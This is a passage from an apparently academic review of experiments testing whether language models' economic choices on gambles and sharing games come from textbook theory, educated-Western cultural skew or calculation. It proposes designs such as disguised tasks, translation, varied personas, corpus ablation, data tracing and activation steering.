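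Asking about more gambles doesn't help if educated respondents' departure is always half the textbook's. Doubling the prize might give departures of +60 for the textbook, +30 for educated respondents and +60 for the model, which is the same equation multiplied by two. In general, if the educated respondents' departure is k times the textbook's on every question, the answers determine only the sum w_T + k·w_E. More questions of this kind would make the estimate of that sum more precise, but they couldn't determine either weight separately.

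The sharing question separates the two sources because the textbook and educated respondents depart in opposite directions. The departures are −30 for the textbook, +10 for educated respondents and −20 for the model, so −30w_T + 10w_E = −20. Only w_T = 0.8 and w_E = 0.4 satisfy both this equation and the earlier one, so the textbook has the stronger influence on this model.

Suppose instead that the model gave away $45, a departure of +15. The weights would then be 0.1 and 1.8. A cultural weight of 1.8 means that the model departs from the average person much further than educated people do, which accurate imitation of them can't explain. This suggests that the equation is missing a third source, such as helpfulness training, though the model could also have an exaggerated picture of educated people. Asking more kinds of questions would help to tell these apart, since exaggeration should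 affect all of them, whereas helpfulness training should mostly affect those that involve other people.

Departures that are almost proportional are also a problem, because a small change in the model's answer can change the weights a lot. Suppose another gamble replaced the sharing question, and on it the textbook departs by +20 and educated respondents by +11. The weights on the textbook and the respondents are 1 and 0 if the model departs by +20, but 0.5 and 1 if it departs by +21. A difference of one dollar would change the result from pure imitation of textbooks to a mixture. With the sharing question, changing the model's departure from −20 to −19 moves the weights only from 0.8 and 0.4 to 0.78 and 0.44.

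Two questions are also too few to test the equation, because some pair of weights will nearly always fit both answers. A researcher needs more questions than weights, and should estimate the weights from some questions, then use them to predict the model's answers to the rest.

Horton and colleagues instead used models to reproduce people's choices. They told models to play selfish, fair-minded or efficient characters in Charness and Rabin's sharing games, with the efficient character caring only about the total payout. They then found the mixture of characters that best matched the human participants' choices. For GPT-4o, this mixture was 53% selfish, 37% efficient and 10% fair-minded. In more complicated games that had not been used to choose the mixtures, the mixtures had an average squared error of 0.094, compared with 0.182 for models that weren't given a character.

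Their weights could not be negative and had to add up to 1. That makes sense for a mixture of characters, but a similar limit would hide a missing source. In the invented example with the $45 gift, the best nonnegative weights that add up to at most 1 are about 0.01 for textbooks and 0.99 for educated Westerners. A researcher who looked only at those weights would conclude that the model imitated educated Westerners almost perfectly, although the weights account for only half of its departure on the gamble.

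Using people's actual answers in the equation is also safer than using attitudes estimated from them. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* fitted two versions of prospect theory to the same American choices. The exponent that describes attitudes to risk was 0.04 in one version, which implies extreme caution, and 0.87 in the other, close to the risk-neutral value of 1. Both versions fitted about equally well, so the human departure that a model has to match could depend on which formula the researcher prefers.

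Even with good data, the equation has two limitations. First, the "textbook" answer to the sharing question has to be that of a selfish agent, because standard theory allows any amount of giving. Second, the equation has no separate weight for calculation. On gambles, calculation gives the same answer as the textbook, so w_T includes the effects of both, and separating them takes other kinds of experiment.

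### What each design could show

The table lists five designs and the result that would favour each explanation.

| Design | Textbook | Cultural skew | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed choosers beside human samples | Closest to the expected-value agent on gambles and the selfish agent on sharing | Closest to educated Western samples on both | Closest to the expected-value agent on gambles, no prediction on sharing |
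| Disguised or altered tasks | Applies the same rule to the new payoffs | Changes its choices as educated Westerners do | Follows the payoffs where the sums are easy |
| Translation | No change | Moves towards speakers of the new language, if the skew comes from text in each language | No change, if its arithmetic is equally good |
| Personas with separate traits | Default matches economics graduates from any country | Default matches Western graduates in any subject | Default matches mathematically able people from any country |
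| No written reasoning | Falls back on familiar rules | Little change | More errors as the sums get harder |

The expected-value agent is the easiest of these to add, since its choices can be calculated. Leaving it out made Tanzania look like the closest match to the models. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* included the agent, but its human sample was entirely American, so it couldn't show whether models resemble Westerners more than other people. A full comparison needs educated and less educated samples from several countries, all answering the same questions as the models.

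The experiment should also include other programs that make choices. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran twelve small open models through classic experiments. In one, four players each received 20 points a round and decided how much to put into a common pool. People usually contribute about half at first, then gradually less. Eight of the eleven models with enough data matched people in the first round, but none did in the tenth, and only one model's contributions fell over time.

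The first-round match may mean very little, because a model that always answered "half" would also match people in that round. One of the eight models, Qwen3-14B, contributed exactly half in both the first and last rounds. A simple programmed player that contributes more when others do was closer to people over the whole game, with its contributions falling from 48% of its points to 7%. Studies of sharing should also include a chooser that always gives half, since it would look generous.

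### Has the model seen the question before?

If a model repeats a published result from its training data, its answer doesn't show how it would choose in a new experiment. Researchers can check for this by changing a task in ways that shouldn't affect a real preference. Horton and colleagues did this with a well-known question about whether it is fair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. They gave GPT-4 political personas, from socialist to libertarian, and it generally judged price rises fairer under the right-leaning ones.

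They then asked GPT-4 to write ten variants with other goods and events, such as a bakery that raises the price of bread before a holiday, and ten "adversarial" variants meant to change the answers. The political pattern appeared in both sets. This suggests the model was not just reciting the answer to the shovel question, although having GPT-4 write its own adversarial variants is a fairly weak test. The result also can't show whether the pattern comes from textbooks or everyday text, since both link political views to opinions about markets.

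Changing the payoffs reveals more than changing the story. In an ultimatum game over 100 points, a refusal normally leaves both players with nothing. People often reject offers below about a third, although accepting any positive offer would earn them more points. Bin Tareaf altered the game so that a player who refused received 40 points. Offers of 33 or 37 are then the decisive test, because a model that had memorised the human pattern would accept them, while a model that followed the payoffs would refuse.

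When models made the offers themselves, most never offered between 30 and 40, so their responses to offers in this range were unknown. Bin Tareaf therefore also gave every model the same schedule of offers from 10 to 50. Only R1-Distill, the one model with reasoning training, switched from rejecting to accepting at the profitable level, rejecting 37 and accepting 40. Qwen3-32B rejected 30 but accepted 33 and 37, so it switched at the usual human level instead. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including 10 points when it could have had 40.

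R1-Distill's answers fit both calculation and the textbook's selfish player. They might also fit imitation of people, who would probably refuse 37 points if refusing gave them 40. The study's human figures come from the original games, so they don't show whether people would do this. To test the cultural-skew explanation, researchers would have to give the altered game to people too.

Disguising a task can also change a model's choices for reasons unrelated to memory. Swapping the order in which a repeated prisoner's dilemma listed the two actions reduced Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Changes that only presented the same information differently had a statistically significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes to the content did in 56 of 111. Researchers who disguise a task should therefore compare the result with the effects of several changes to the original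 that keep its information the same.

Bin Tareaf also asked models, outside the game, whether they could name the experiment from its instructions. This check is useful, but recognising a game doesn't prove that a model used what it remembered. Horton and colleagues' models, for example, chose differently from Charness and Rabin's participants even though the models had almost certainly been trained on the study. In another condition, Bin Tareaf named the experiment in the instructions. If naming it doesn't change the choices of a model that hadn't recognised it, those choices are less likely to come from memory of the published result.

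### Changing the language or the person

Translating a question is an imperfect test of culture because it can also change what the words mean. When Horton and colleagues translated the price-rise question into ten languages, liberal personas became more tolerant of price rises than moderate ones. They suggest that political labels such as "liberal" mean different things outside English-speaking countries. If so, the models could have applied the same attitudes in every language and still given different answers, because the translated labels described different people.

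*Cash or Comfort?* (2025) asked models whether they would accept sums from €0.10 to €1,000 in return for an inconvenience such as lost time. Changing the language altered their choices more than any other change to the prompt. It also made the boundary between the sums they accepted and those they refused less clear, and their choices did not clearly follow the cost of living where people speak each language. In Song and colleagues' study, prompting models in Chinese likewise moved them further from Chinese respondents.

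This noise can look like a cultural shift if a researcher compares only averages. Suppose a model accepts every offer above €20 in English but answers almost at random in another language. It will accept some lower offers and refuse some higher ones, and its average price may move in either direction. A good translation test would therefore include plain arithmetic questions, several independent translations, and a repeat of each question to measure noise, as well as a comparison with the answers of people who speak the language.

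Personas raise a similar problem when they change several traits together. Dubedy (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4.1 play a slot machine as a rich, middle-income or poor person. The poor character played an average of 37.4 rounds and the rich one 1.1. But Dubedy also instructed the rich character to "Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk" and the poor one to take calculated risks to improve its finances. Dubedy argues that the behaviour went beyond these instructions, for example in how long the poor character kept playing. Because wealth and instructions always changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

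The expected-value questions in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Yang and Tam, 2025) have a different weakness. The researchers suggest that these questions were too complex for the models to take personal traits into account. They gave two small models 400 detailed personas. When they asked directly about attitudes to risk, Llama 3 (8B) described 44% of the men and 4% of the women as risk-loving. But when the models compared gambles with sure amounts, age and gender made no significant difference.

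The prompt may have caused the same result by stating each gamble's expected value. For a 30% chance of $200 and a 70% chance of $100, the prompt listed an expected value of $130. OLMo-2-7B's fitted attitudes to gains and losses were almost exactly risk neutral for every group, as they would be if it had compared each sure amount with the stated expected value.

An experiment could ask a model to answer as different people, varying their education, nationality and economics training separately. It could compare school leavers with graduates, Americans with Tanzanians, and economics graduates with history graduates, in every combination that makes sense. Adding physics graduates would help, because economists are usually good at mathematics too. If the model's default answers matched those it gave as an economist but not as a physicist, that would favour the textbook explanation. If they matched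 both, calculation would be a more likely source.

These results would still depend on what the model has learned about each group. A model that had learned to associate all graduates with risk neutrality would give the same answer when playing an American historian as when playing a Tanzanian economist, whatever the source of its default answers. Researchers should therefore compare each persona's answers with those of real people who have the same traits. Earlier results with a persona that was "very bad at math" show that a model can easily act out errors on request.

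### Answering without working

Preventing a model from writing out its reasoning should make calculation harder. Buchanan and Foster required single-letter answers, which they compare to people's fast, intuitive judgments, but a model can still do arithmetic internally before giving one. A large model can easily produce 60 after reading about a 60% chance of $100, so giving that answer without written reasoning is not evidence against calculation.

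Pairs of nearly identical gambles would make a better test. A 40% chance of $800 has an expected value of $320, and a 39% chance of $823 has an expected value of $320.97. Almost any attitude to risk implies about the same price for both, but 0.39 × 823 is harder to calculate. If a model prices the easy gamble at $320 without writing out its reasoning, scattered answers near $321 for the hard one would mean it was probably calculating expected values. An answer around $150 for the hard one would mean it may have used a cautious attitude learned from people instead.

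Allowing more reasoning isn't a clean test of calculation either. In Bin Tareaf's repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player gains in any single round by defecting, whatever the other does. Qwen3-8B always cooperated under the standard instructions, but telling it to reason step by step reduced its cooperation by 99 percentage points. The model could have worked out from the payoffs that defecting was profitable, or the extra writing could have led it to recall the textbook solution. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by using unfamiliar games in which finding the profitable choice takes the same amount of arithmetic.

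### Changing what the model learned

All these designs compare choices after training has finished. Testing what caused the choices requires comparing models whose training differed in a known way.

Developers have already made one such change by post-training their models. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 models trained only to predict text against post-trained versions from the same developers. The models had to predict 10,050 decisions people had made in multi-round games, such as bargaining over money. The versions without post-training predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons.

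The result reversed for single-round games, where post-trained models won by about four to one, and for choices between lotteries, where they won by about two to one. In the single-round games, their predictions were also closer to Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training biases models towards normative behaviour.

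In this argument, "normative" can mean either cooperative and fair or consistent with equilibrium. The researchers expected post-training to favour cooperative and fair behaviour because human raters approve of it. But the evidence from single-round games concerns equilibrium, which in a prisoner's dilemma means defecting. Only a move towards equilibrium directly supports the textbook explanation. Better predictions of people's lottery choices don't show a move towards expected value. The models were also predicting other people's decisions, and post-training combines so many kinds of example that we can't tell from the comparison which kind mattered.

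A more specific experiment would remove economics text from an open training corpus. Researchers would train one small model on the full corpus, another without texts about economic choice, and a third with an equal amount of randomly chosen text removed. They would then give all three the same post-training and the same gambles. If only the model trained without economics text did not price gambles at expected value, and its arithmetic was as good as the others', the result would strongly support the textbook explanation.

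If the price stayed the same, the textbook explanation could still be right. Mathematics books also contain exercises on the fair price of a bet, and a filter for economics might leave them in. Either kind of text might be enough by itself, so removing only one might change nothing. Researchers would have to remove the economics texts and the betting exercises separately, then together, while keeping other mathematics in the corpus. They would also have to filter the post-training examples, which could otherwise teach the model the same habit.

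The matching test for cultural skew is harder to design. Educated Western writing makes up so much of a typical corpus that removing it would also remove much of the model's general knowledge. A fairer test would replace some of it with educated writing from elsewhere on the same subjects. It is easier to add text than remove it, so a researcher could also continue training one copy of a model on economics books and another on ordinary Western discussions of money. Any change in the copies' choices would show how such text can affect a model, but not how the original training text had shaped its choices.

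Tracing starts with an answer, such as $60, and looks for the training documents that made it more likely. A simple method searches the corpus for passages that resemble the question. More advanced methods estimate how the answer's probability would have changed if a given document had been missing. If the top-ranked documents were worked exercises, that would favour the textbook explanation; people describing what they would pay would favour cultural skew, and unrelated arithmetic would favour calculation.

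A document can resemble a question without having influenced how the model answers it. A news story about a lottery, for example, might rank highly because it uses the same words. Researchers could reduce this problem by tracing which documents raised the probability of answering $60 relative to $30, since a story that only mentions lotteries should raise both about equally. But if the model learned its answer from a very large number of small exercises, no single document may matter much. Estimates of a document's influence are also approximate, so a convincing study would remove the documents it identified, retrain the model and check whether the answer changed.

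Fine-tuning takes much less computation than retraining, and several studies have used it to change economic choices. Buchanan and Foster gave models specific attitudes to risk, and Lu and colleagues made GPT-4o more selfish by training it on solved dilemmas. Liu, Yang and Tam trained models to prefer statements that suited each persona's attitude to risk, and they report a significant improvement. The personas' attitudes came from a model's own classifications, so the training could strengthen that model's stereotypes without adding any new information about real people.

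Researchers can also change a model's choices without further training. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) had Gemma-2-9B choose between two gambles, then paired the one it chose with a new random gamble, and so on. After 3,000 choices, the gambles it had chosen most often showed what it preferred. They then found the pattern of internal activity that best predicted these preferences. Adding this pattern while the model answered made the model take more risks, and subtracting the pattern made it more cautious.

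This shows that something in the model can control its choices about risk, but not where it came from. The same activity could have developed from finance textbooks, arguments about gambling, or both. A simpler pattern, based on the difference between words about risk and words about safety, had little effect, so the influential pattern was more than a general association with the word "risk".

Successful fine-tuning has the same limitation. If a model learns to price gambles at expected value from economics exercises, then such exercises can produce that choice, but the original model may have learned it from something else. Fine-tuning on survey answers from educated Westerners would probably also make a model answer like them, and that would be no evidence that the original model imitates them.

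Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on textbook solutions about gambles and another on the prices educated people put on gambles, then test both on sharing, waiting and reworded questions that neither had seen. If the textbook copy reproduced the original model's whole pattern of choices, including its mistakes, and the other copy did not, textbooks would become the more likely source. A match on gambles alone would prove little, because Buchanan and Foster's two fine-tuned copies had very different attitudes to risk, and the original can't have learned both as its default.
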